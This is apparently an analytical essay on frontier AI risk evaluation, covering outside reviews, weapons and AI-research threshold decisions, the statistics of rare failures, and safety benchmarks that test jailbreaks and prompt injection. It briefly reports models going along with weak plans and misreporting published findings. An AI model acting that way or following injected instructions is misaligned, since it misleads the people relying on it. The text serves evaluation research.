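A time-horizon estimate still needs tasks that the model fails. Opus 4.6 solved over 80% of the suite, and only a dozen or so tasks remained that the best models couldn't do reliably. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with an upper 95% confidence bound of 60 hours. The model's success on many short tasks ruled out a very low horizon, but the suite had too few hard tasks to rule out a very high one. Ruling out danger requires using the upper bound, because the argument depends on the most that the model might be able to do.

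Longer tasks would lower the bound, but people have to do them first. If METR wrote 50 tasks of 32 hours each and had two specialists complete each one, the specialists would work 3,200 hours. At $300 an hour, that would cost $960,000, plus the cost of writing and checking the tasks.

A large AI company can afford a million dollars, but time is a harder problem. Someone has to write, check and time every task before a test can measure anything, and models improve meanwhile. On ARC-AGI-2, Anthropic reported 37.6% for Opus 4.5 and about 69% for Opus 4.6, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% nine months later. If tests keep saturating at that speed and nobody builds a much harder one in the meantime, by mid-2027 there may be no fixed benchmark written in 2026 or earlier that can rule out dangerous abilities in the best models. The weakest point of this projection is that some abilities may improve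 much more slowly than puzzle-solving.

METR's more recent work depends less on its own tasks. In September 2026, Anthropic published METR's findings on Claude Mythos 5.1. METR had received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, the company's answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a member of the team that tracks AI research ability. It also had ten working days of access to the model, with its reasoning visible, and ran three tests:

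- Sunlight, in which the model carries out open-ended research and writes a report
- Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly
- Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which tests reasoning about ideas

Mythos 5.1 did very well on the contest, but METR thought Anthropic might have trained its models on similar tasks. The model performed below expert level on the other two tests, which call for more judgement. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The published findings give no time horizon.

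### Harder tests

When models pass a test, the obvious response is to build a harder one. To study whether models could help design new biological agents, Anthropic worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, on a task that uses unpublished data. The model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from an unnamed measurement. It must predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that score highly. Dyno had already given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology.

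Anthropic set two thresholds, the 75th percentile of the human participants and the best human result. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower one on both parts of the task. On prediction, it also beat the 90th percentile, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human result. Anthropic concludes that the model matches the top performers in that job market. So even a difficult test with secret data and an unusually strong human comparison was already close to being unable to rule out dangerous capabilities.

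The result may also understate what the model can do. Mythos 5.1 had two hours and a million tokens (the fragments of text that models process). Its results improved on every measure when Anthropic gave it 24 hours, two million tokens, and eight graded attempts by an older model to study. Testers who want to know the most a model can do should give it the larger budget, even though this makes the comparison with people unfair.

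Anthropic describes success on this task as "necessary but insufficient" for designing novel biological sequences, so a low score would have been evidence that the model could not design them. The model scored high, but the task does not test the harder parts of making a weapon, such as choosing a good approach and getting it to work in a laboratory.

### Uplift trials

Anthropic ran two uplift trials for Opus 4.6. In the first, 20 molecular biologists with doctorates had up to 20 hours over three days to write detailed plans for novel biological work, some with the model and some with only the internet. Anthropic had said in advance that it would find the result worrying only if the groups differed significantly and at least some participants fully succeeded. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but there was no plan that the expert graders broadly agreed was highly creative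 or likely to succeed, so Anthropic took the result as reassuring.

In the second trial, specialists had to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders counted critical failures, mistakes serious enough to ruin the protocol, out of a possible 18. Groups using three successive models got these results:

| Model | Days allowed | Average critical failures | Average score |
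|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 | 0.61 |

The rows are ordered by how much time participants had, and both measures improve steadily down the table. The older Opus 4.5 looks more helpful than Opus 4.6, but its users had an extra day. Anthropic acknowledges that the varying conditions may explain some of the differences in results. Each trial had its own control group, so comparisons within a trial are more reliable than comparisons between models.

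Anthropic also lowered the threshold for Opus 4.6. It had earlier treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important signal, but reduced that figure to 1.8, which it said experts considered closer to what a real laboratory would require. The change didn't affect the result, since 6.6 is above both figures. But if a later model's users averaged three failures, that would count as an important signal only under the old threshold.

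Another weakness of trials with people is that they are slow, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier version of Opus 4.6 and used the automated tests to check that its abilities were similar to the final version's. The trials therefore still depended on the saturated benchmarks they had replaced.

### Real problems

Testers can give models real work, as OpenAI did in GPT-6 Astra's browser trial, instead of inventing tasks. Nobody has to know the answer beforehand, and the model can't have memorised a solution that didn't yet exist.

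But such problems are poorly suited to ruling out danger. A model that breaks into a well-defended browser clearly has that ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that a model is safe, because an unsolved problem may be harder than the harm people are worried about. A model that fails to prove an open conjecture might still be able to help make a known poison. Once somebody publishes a solution, later models may learn it in training, so only models tested on the same batch of new problems can be compared fairly.

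Tests built from problems that a company has solved internally but never published avoid part of this difficulty. Anthropic built one called CoBench from faults its engineers had diagnosed in their own systems. The model gets the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents as they stood at an earlier date, and must find the root cause of the fault. Another model grades its answer against what the engineers found. Anthropic believes a model capable of fully replacing its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower.

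There is again a test that models fail, so the rule-out argument can be used again. Its strength depends on the 85% figure, which is Anthropic's own estimate. The test also covers only diagnosis, which is a small part of research. And Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, although employees found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have investigated less for the same number of tokens.

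### Outside reviewers

With surveys, internal trials and private benchmarks, the public has to trust the company that wants to release the model. An outside reviewer with access to internal information can check the results. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 decision shows that such a reviewer can find a lot, but that the findings can arrive late.

Anthropic gave METR a confidential supplement with the survey questions, details of the follow-ups and some results from its monitoring of research speed. METR found four significant problems in the reasoning, the most important of which concerned the survey's question. Even if a model can't fully replace an entry-level researcher, it might speed up AI research dramatically, for instance by running all the experiments while people choose the direction. Ruling out full automation therefore doesn't rule out the danger the threshold is meant to catch.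 Anthropic had also assumed that AI research could serve as an early warning for other sciences, and METR wanted an argument for this.

METR began its official review on 6 March 2026, after Opus 4.6 was released, and published it on 8 May. By then Anthropic had already described a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover. METR was confident partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. That is good evidence, but it isn't available when a model is first released.

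The terms of access also limited METR's independence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it did not do so or remove anything. METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive details. METR (2026) published two versions, one based on Anthropic's report as it stood and one that anticipated corrections, and recommends reading the first.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an external review of the company's risk reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed out that the Trust hadn't requested one for the August 2026 report and urged it to do so next time. Government testers have access too, but they publish less. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation spent a week examining whether Opus 4.6 could help biology experts in ways that matter to national security. The system card describes the exercise but gives no results.

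### The threshold decisions of late 2026

Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, the new version puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. The thresholds also changed. A model now reaches the higher weapons threshold if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon.

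Anthropic decided in September that Mythos 5.1 did not meet this description. The automated tests were inconclusive, so the company relied on experts who worked through attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given a model the top rating, which is for help comparable to that of a world-leading expert. The experts found that the model rarely suggested new ideas, that it went along with weak plans, and that it sometimes misreported published findings.

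In one exercise that points the other way, five teams, each pairing PhD biologists with people skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The two teams that included plant-disease specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic agrees that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise, which is close to what the threshold describes. The argument for placing the model below the threshold is that an ordinary specialist is far from a world leader, and that planning a defence on paper is easier than developing a weapon.

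So few opinions can't support a confident verdict, especially in chemistry, where the three experts disagreed so widely that their opinions barely support any verdict. Anthropic admits some uncertainty, partly because the experts used an earlier version of the model without safety training, whose weaknesses may have been worse than those of the finished one. If so, the experts didn't see the model at its best, which weakens the case for ruling out danger. Anthropic reduced the risk from a wrong verdict by giving Mythos 5.1 the same expanded restrictions on biology as Mythos 5, even though it judged both models to be below the threshold.

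The threshold for AI research had moved further. In February, a model met it if it could replace an entry-level researcher. By September, there were two ways to meet it. A model could be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which is much harder than replacing an entry-level researcher, or AI could have dramatically accelerated progress, which the company takes to mean a sustained doubling of the pace. The second condition addresses METR's objection that research could speed up dramatically without full automation.

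Anthropic didn't run the old automated research tests on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them. The most important evidence was that employees who had used the model every day didn't think it was close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. CoBench, METR's findings and a common scale that combines many benchmarks supported the same conclusion. For smaller models, a comparison can be enough. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 hadn't reached the research threshold because it did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. Saturated tests can still support this kind of comparison when the weaker model scores clearly lower, but the conclusion depends on the judgement about the stronger model being right.

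Acceleration is also hard to measure. Anthropic employees had estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, a figure METR suspects was too high. Anthropic put the effect on overall progress at less than double. The company's indicators lag behind events, and it withholds many of them from the public. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic found no doubling in its August risk report but was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests had saturated and it saw early signs of acceleration.

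A decision at release also comes late for this risk, because a company can use a model for research before anyone outside has access to it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic didn't intend to release. In November 2026, Anthropic found that its AI-research threshold had been met, based on the models it expected to have in future. A company that decides this way no longer needs a current model to pass or fail a test, but it does need a sound forecast of future models.

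### How OpenAI's practice compares

OpenAI also relies on human judgement when its tests can no longer rule out danger. Anthropic surveyed 16 of its own employees about AI research, while OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts about its highest biology threshold. Outsiders have less to gain from a reassuring answer, but they usually know less about what an unreleased model can do. Both companies treat their best models as having crossed the lower biology thresholds and apply the safeguards, so a saturated test does little harm there.

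OpenAI and Anthropic differed more over hacking. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, while Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two tiers, though it said the model was getting closer to the upper one. To reach the upper tier, a model must run whole operations on its own and develop new methods of attack, and Anthropic had not yet seen Mythos 5.1 develop new methods. Each company wrote its own definition and chose its own evidence, so the ratings don't show that Astra is more dangerous than Mythos 5.1.

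Outsiders checking such decisions depend on what the companies publish. Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5* describes OpenAI's system card for that model as less forthcoming than Anthropic's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses a common reporting standard, STREAM, to compare how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind documented their chemical and biological tests that spring. A standard like this lets readers see which parts of a rule-out a company has documented, such as the threshold it set and the tools it gave the model, but it can't provide a test that the model still fails.

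## How much risk a very low failure rate leaves

The first premise in the case for releasing a capable model is that its remaining failures add up to a tolerable amount of harm. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) sets out the basic calculation, which multiplies the failure rate by the number of requests. A model that fails once in a thousand requests will fail about 100,000 times in 100 million. How much harm those failures cause depends on how serious they are. The calculation also requires a failure rate, and a test that the model almost never fails gives only a rough estimate of it.

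### The rule of three

Suppose a model gets through *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, it passes each trial with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, the upper limit on *p* is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

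*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the rule of three, zero failures in 1,000 trials leaves a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate. At that rate, 100 million similar requests would produce 300,000 failures. If the model fails once in the 1,000 trials, the bound rises to about 0.47%. OpenAI reported a failure rate of 0.01% for GPT-6 Astra when users tried to override a developer's instructions. A tester would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to bring the upper bound down to that rate.

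Doctors have the same problem with rare complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who read reports of a zero complication rate or have not yet had a disaster themselves.

The bound is the highest failure rate that is plausible given the result, and the true rate may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds in later calculations to be cautious can lead to worse decisions. If a tester initially considers every failure rate equally likely, 1,000 trials without a failure give an expected rate of about 0.1%, a third of the bound. Knowing how similar models have behaved could raise or lower that estimate substantially.

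A clean result, meaning one with no failures, is less reassuring when the failure is rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated this for AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. A model that fails 0.5% of the time is about 14 times as likely to produce a clean result as one that fails 1% of the time, so a clean result is good evidence for the lower rate. But a model that fails 0.05% of the time is only 1.3 times as likely to produce one as a model that fails 0.1% of the time. A model with a 0.1% failure rate would get through all 520 requests without a failure 59% of the time.

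Kaur also calculated how many trials without a failure it takes to shift the odds by a factor of 100 from a given failure rate toward half that rate. It takes 915 trials for a rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. Most public safety tests have between a few hundred and about two thousand prompts, so they are large enough to provide useful evidence about common failures but much too small for rare and catastrophic ones.

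### Test prompts are not a sample of real use

The figure of 300,000 failures applies only to requests like those in the test. The derivation treats the trials as a random sample of the requests the tester wants to know about, but testers usually write or select their prompts.

A test can overstate the overall risk if its requests are rare in real use. If all 1,000 trials ask for help with stalking, but only one real request in 10,000 does, then 100 million real requests include 10,000 about stalking. The 0.3% upper bound on the failure rate allows at most 30 failures among them. OpenAI's benchmark of difficult conversations similarly overstates the failure rate in ordinary use, because hard cases are less common there.

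A test can also underestimate the failure rate. Suppose 1% of real requests come at the end of very long conversations, the model fails on 2% of those requests, and the test contains no long conversations. Users would then encounter 20,000 such failures in 100 million requests, and the tester would see none of them, however many times they reran the test.

A test that finds no failures puts no limit on failures in use unless there is reason to think the test resembles use. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 messages that people had sent to chatbots, using two standard measures of text similarity. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the messages. Those messages came from ordinary users, though, and people who deliberately misuse a model may write prompts much more like the benchmarks. Kaur knows of no large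 public collection of real attacks that could settle this. Deployment simulation, which uses an unreleased model to regenerate replies in recent real conversations, reduces the mismatch, but its sample size still limits how rare a failure it can detect.

### Near-duplicate prompts

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent. Many test sets contain groups of prompts written from one template, and a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the others for the same reason. The extra versions then add less information than the same number of independent prompts would.

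Statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If each family has *m* prompts and the correlation between results within a family is *ρ*, then

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

and the effective number of trials is the actual number divided by the design effect. Take 100 templates with 10 variants each and a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 1,000 prompts act like about 180 independent trials. With no failures, the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 1.6%.

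Kaur cautions that putting an effective sample size into the rule of three is only a rough shortcut, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate. For the same example, that model gives a bound of about 1.0%. The shortcut's bound is therefore too high here, but the model's bound is still more than three times the original.

On real tests, the correction can be small or large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared standard errors with and without it for Anthropic models on three tests of general ability. The correction increased the standard error by 10% on RACE-H, a set of school reading questions. It tripled the standard error on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, so its 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

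Sampling several replies to the same prompt also creates clusters, and developers don't always report enough to account for them. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic took five replies to each of 328 prompts and reported that in four cases the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, but users' risk depends on the rate per reply. The card doesn't give the number of bad replies among the 1,640, so that rate could have been anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

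### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best measurements of how failures cluster. The study tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It measured ability, so its results are not evidence about how safely the models behave, but its design would suit a safety test well.

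The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that need the same skill. The team at Google sampled six answers to every question and estimated how often a single answer is right and how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each, which takes sixteen correct answers in a row. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single answers but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure.

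GPT-6.2 Astra did best on both, with 97.8% and 92.4%. If its sixteen answers had been independent, a model with a 97.8% success rate would have gotten all sixteen right only 70% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because Astra nearly always got a question right on every try or wrong on every try. It answered 97.9% of the questions correctly at least once in four tries, and 97.5% correctly all four times. Rewording a question affected the results more than repeating it. Among the twelve best models, the correlation between results on different questions in a family was only 0.09 to 0.20. With correlations in that range, the design-effect shortcut would put the upper bound on the failure rate at roughly 0.5% to 0.8% for the 1,000 clean trials from 100 templates.

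If refusals of harmful requests behave the same way, a safety tester learns more from ten rewordings of a request than from ten repeats of it. That may hold only for the strongest models. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, answered 85% of the questions correctly at least once in four tries but only 61% in all four. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found similar inconsistency in refusals by Llama 3.1 8B, an older and much smaller model. The researchers collected 20 replies to each harmful prompt and treated the majority response as the model's settled behaviour. A single reply differed from that behaviour on about 7.5% of prompts, and the majority of three replies differed from it on about 5%.

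Scoring by consistency also widens the gap between models that look almost tied. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on sixteen in a row. Part of the increase arises because small error rates compound. The gap grows to about four and a half times its size, but the margins of error also grow, to about three times theirs, so the stricter score separates the two models better, but by less than the raw gap suggests.

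These figures are not error rates for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong. They also counted refusals of these harmless questions as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points on the stricter measure.

### Showing that a new model is better

A developer whose last model failed 1% of trials may want to show that the new one fails only 0.5%. The number of trials that each model needs is roughly

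*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two failure rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of announcing a difference that isn't there, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that is. For 1% against 0.5%, the bracket is 0.0149 and the squared difference is 0.000025, which makes *n* about 4,700. For 0.1% against 0.05%, it is about 47,000.

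The required number of test questions is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so a developer that halves its model's failure rate with every release has to double the size of the test each time to show the improvement. Existing tests are already too small. Of the eight public suites that Kaur examined, none had at least an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench had a 23% chance, and the largest suite, with 2,100 questions, had a 59% chance.

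Testers need fewer trials if they give both models the same prompts and compare the results prompt by prompt, as Miller recommends. In the most favourable case, the new model fails on half of the prompts the old one failed on and on no others, and about 1,600 shared prompts are enough to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% one. If the two models fail on unrelated prompts, this method doesn't reduce the number of trials needed.

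### Mistakes by the grader

All of this assumes that the grader is always right. When failures are rare, even a good grader can produce more false alarms than there are real failures.

Suppose a model gives 100,000 replies and truly fails in 0.1% of them. A grader misses 20% of those failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of the acceptable replies.

| | Replies | Flagged as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 100 | 80 |
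| Acceptable replies | 99,900 | About 500 |
| Total | 100,000 | About 580 |

The measured failure rate is 0.58%, almost six times the true rate, and 86% of the flags are wrong. Medical screening has the same problem. *The First Positive* considers a condition that affects one person in 250,000. Even if a test for it wrongly flags only one healthy person in 13,000, just 4.9% of its positive results are correct.

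False alarms would also keep the measured rate at 0.5% even if the developer fixed every failure. If it fixed half of them, the rate would fall from 0.58% to 0.54%, and detecting a change that small would take about 550,000 trials per model instead of 47,000.

When the grader's error rates are known, a tester can undo their effect on average. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Written for failure rates, it is

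true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

With the numbers above, (0.5795% − 0.5%) / 0.795 gives back 0.1%. But the result depends on a small difference between two larger numbers, so a small error in either changes it a lot. If the tester assumes the grader's false-alarm rate is 0.5% and it is actually 0.6%, the formula gives 0.23%. If it is actually 0.4%, the same assumption gives a rate below zero.

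Lee and colleagues estimate the grader's error rates from a sample of replies that people have also labelled, and widen the confidence interval to allow for the uncertainty. This works well when failures are common, but to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.5% with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points, people would have to label about 125,000 acceptable replies. With 1,000, the standard error is 0.22 points, twice the failure rate the tester is trying to find. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to a pass mark, which limits the risk of certifying an unreliable model when the grader is imperfect.

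An easier remedy is to have people read all 580 flagged replies, which takes a few days and removes the false alarms. But this doesn't catch the 20 real failures that the grader missed. Those are spread among more than 99,000 replies that passed, and someone who read 1,000 of them at random would probably find none. The tester would then report a failure rate of 0.08%, which is much closer to the true rate but too low.

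Comparisons between models can also mislead, because a grader may make more mistakes on one model's writing style than on another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest leftover bias can make the worse one look better. It advises testers to report the grader's error rates and whether they measured them separately for each model.

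### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Nobody can run a billion trials before a release, so researchers have looked for ways to predict rare failures from small samples. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a prompt that seems to fail as an attack may still succeed once in a million attempts. They call the chance that a prompt produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability. Measuring this probability for each prompt gives far more information than recording only a pass or a failure.

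Most of the danger comes from the few prompts most likely to cause a failure, so the team uses a three-step method to forecast how the highest failure probability will rise as the number of prompts grows.

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each test prompt and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*).
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
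3. Extend the line to the share that matters in use, such as the top one in 100,000.

A straight line on this scale means that −ln *p* for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, the worst prompt in 100 might work once in a million tries (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 might work once in 10,000 tries (10⁻⁴), so the exponent shrinks by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase, the worst prompt in 10,000 will work about 0.2% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7% of the time.

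To test the method, the researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely four models were to answer each request with one particular harmful sentence, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among up to 90,000. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way of scoring forecasts that can penalise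 underestimates more heavily.

Researchers can calculate the exact-sentence measure without generating any text, but it misses the same instructions worded any other way. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 full replies per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a telltale keyword. The average forecasting error fell to a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether at least one request would work more than half the time.

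The team also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply when every prompt is tried once. This chance can be high even when no single prompt reliably produces one. If each of a thousand prompts works 0.1% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one will produce a harmful reply, and an attacker who can retry has a higher chance.

These forecasts assume that test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use and that attackers don't adapt to the model, which limits what a developer can conclude from them. The mismatch between tests and use casts doubt on the first assumption, and real attackers do adapt. The experiments also covered models from the Claude 3 generation and extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would require extrapolating over six.

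Other researchers measure rare failures by testing more heavily where failures are likely. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied school mathematics problems built from templates with interchangeable names and numbers. Plain sampling would need some 10 million trials to measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10%. But the failures weren't evenly spread. In one template, the fraction 2/7 appeared in about 82% of a small OpenAI model's failures.

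The researchers therefore trained a sampling procedure to pick failure-prone problems more often, and gave each failure less weight the more they had oversampled it. In the best case, this cut the number of trials by a factor of 156. It also revealed differences that the usual scores do not show. On one template, two models with over 99.9% accuracy had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

Mathematics problems with fixed slots are much easier to search than the requests people might make of a chatbot. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to safety tasks. Its method monitors replies as the model writes them and devotes more of the sampling budget to unfinished replies that seem to be heading towards a failure.

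These methods can estimate only the kinds of failure that their search reaches. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested another such method on models given extra training. Its estimates mostly agreed with direct counts down to a few failures per 100,000 replies. On more complex programming tasks, where code can be insecure in several ways, most standard reweighted estimates were far too low when the search had found few of the ways the model actually failed. Some were far too high because a single rare failure turned up in the sample.

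## Whether a high safety score measures safety

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is named after. The second premise in the case for release is that safety scores measure safety. More trials can't establish this, because every trial uses the test's own definition of failure.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 79 (38%) tied their definitions to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard.

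A model can get a top score on a safety test without being safe. The test may track general ability, so that any capable model passes. It may give full marks to a model that refuses everything. Its scoring rule may favour a model that can't tell safe from unsafe. Or the test may measure only one narrow behaviour but have a much broader name.

### Tests that track general ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) introduced a check for the first of these problems. The title is the paper's term for presenting gains in ability as gains in safety. The method tests whether generally more capable models also score higher on a safety benchmark.

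1. Give a group of models a set of ordinary ability tests. Put the scores in a table with one row per model and one column per test, and rescale each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Find the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most, which statisticians call the first principal component. A model's value on this combination is its capabilities score.
3. Rank the models by capabilities score and by safety score, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the rankings. It is 1 if they agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

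Ren and colleagues used twelve ability tests. For 26 chat models, the combination in step 2 accounted for 71% of the variation in scores on these tests. The tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly is hard to distinguish from another ability test. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with ability |
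|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular falsehoods | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests in known disguises | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
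| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated closely with models' general ability. More capable models did better on ETHICS, which measures whether a model can recognise a moral consideration, but worse on MACHIAVELLI, which measures what it does in a game. A developer who reported only ETHICS scores could appear to be making steady moral progress just by training larger models.

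The formula for a safety score can also make it depend on ability without anyone noticing. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time but always states 100% confidence is overconfident, yet it gets a better Brier score of 0.05. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy had a correlation of 0.955 with the Brier score and 0.20 with a measure of calibration error alone.

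### Safety that improves with ability

Some safety properties ought to improve with ability. A chatbot that understands hints better is safer because it will notice more users who are thinking of suicide. Ren and colleagues accept this, and argue that if larger models will solve a problem anyway, safety researchers should work on something else and developers shouldn't claim credit for special progress on safety. Their companion essay, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, also denies that safety and ability are independent.

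The correlation between safety scores and ability is therefore good evidence about whether a company has done anything for safety beyond building a stronger model, but weaker evidence about whether the test measures safety. If the correlation is high, the test may be a mislabelled ability test, or it may measure a real safety property that grows with ability. Telling these apart requires checking whether high-scoring models behave better in situations outside the test. A low correlation doesn't show that the test measures safety either, since random scores would also be unrelated to ability.

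A real improvement in one aspect of safety can come with a larger increase in risk elsewhere. The models that scored best on TruthfulQA tended to know the most about weapons, so a developer can't infer from a better TruthfulQA score that the overall risk has fallen.

The estimates are also rough. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.7. Saturation makes the method even less useful, because when the leading models tie near the ceiling, chance largely determines their order, and the correlation with ability falls towards zero whatever the test measures. A saturated ability test could then be mistaken for an independent test of safety. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* warns that correlations change as models improve, and notes that TruthfulQA had tracked ability less closely among weaker models. The figures in the table come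 from models that are now more than two years old, so they may not hold for current ones.

### A constant answer that beats real models

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. They ran the benchmarks' official code on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, and measured the models' general knowledge with two standard tests, MMLU and GPQA.

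- R-Judge asks a model to read records of an agent's actions and decide whether each record is unsafe.
- InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys hostile instructions hidden in the material that its tools return.
- AgentDojo tests the same weakness in a simulated workplace.
- AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks with several steps and measures how much of the work it completes.

The most clear-cut result concerns R-Judge's main score, F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

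F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Consider a program that answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is simply *p*, the share of records that are unsafe. Putting these into the formula gives

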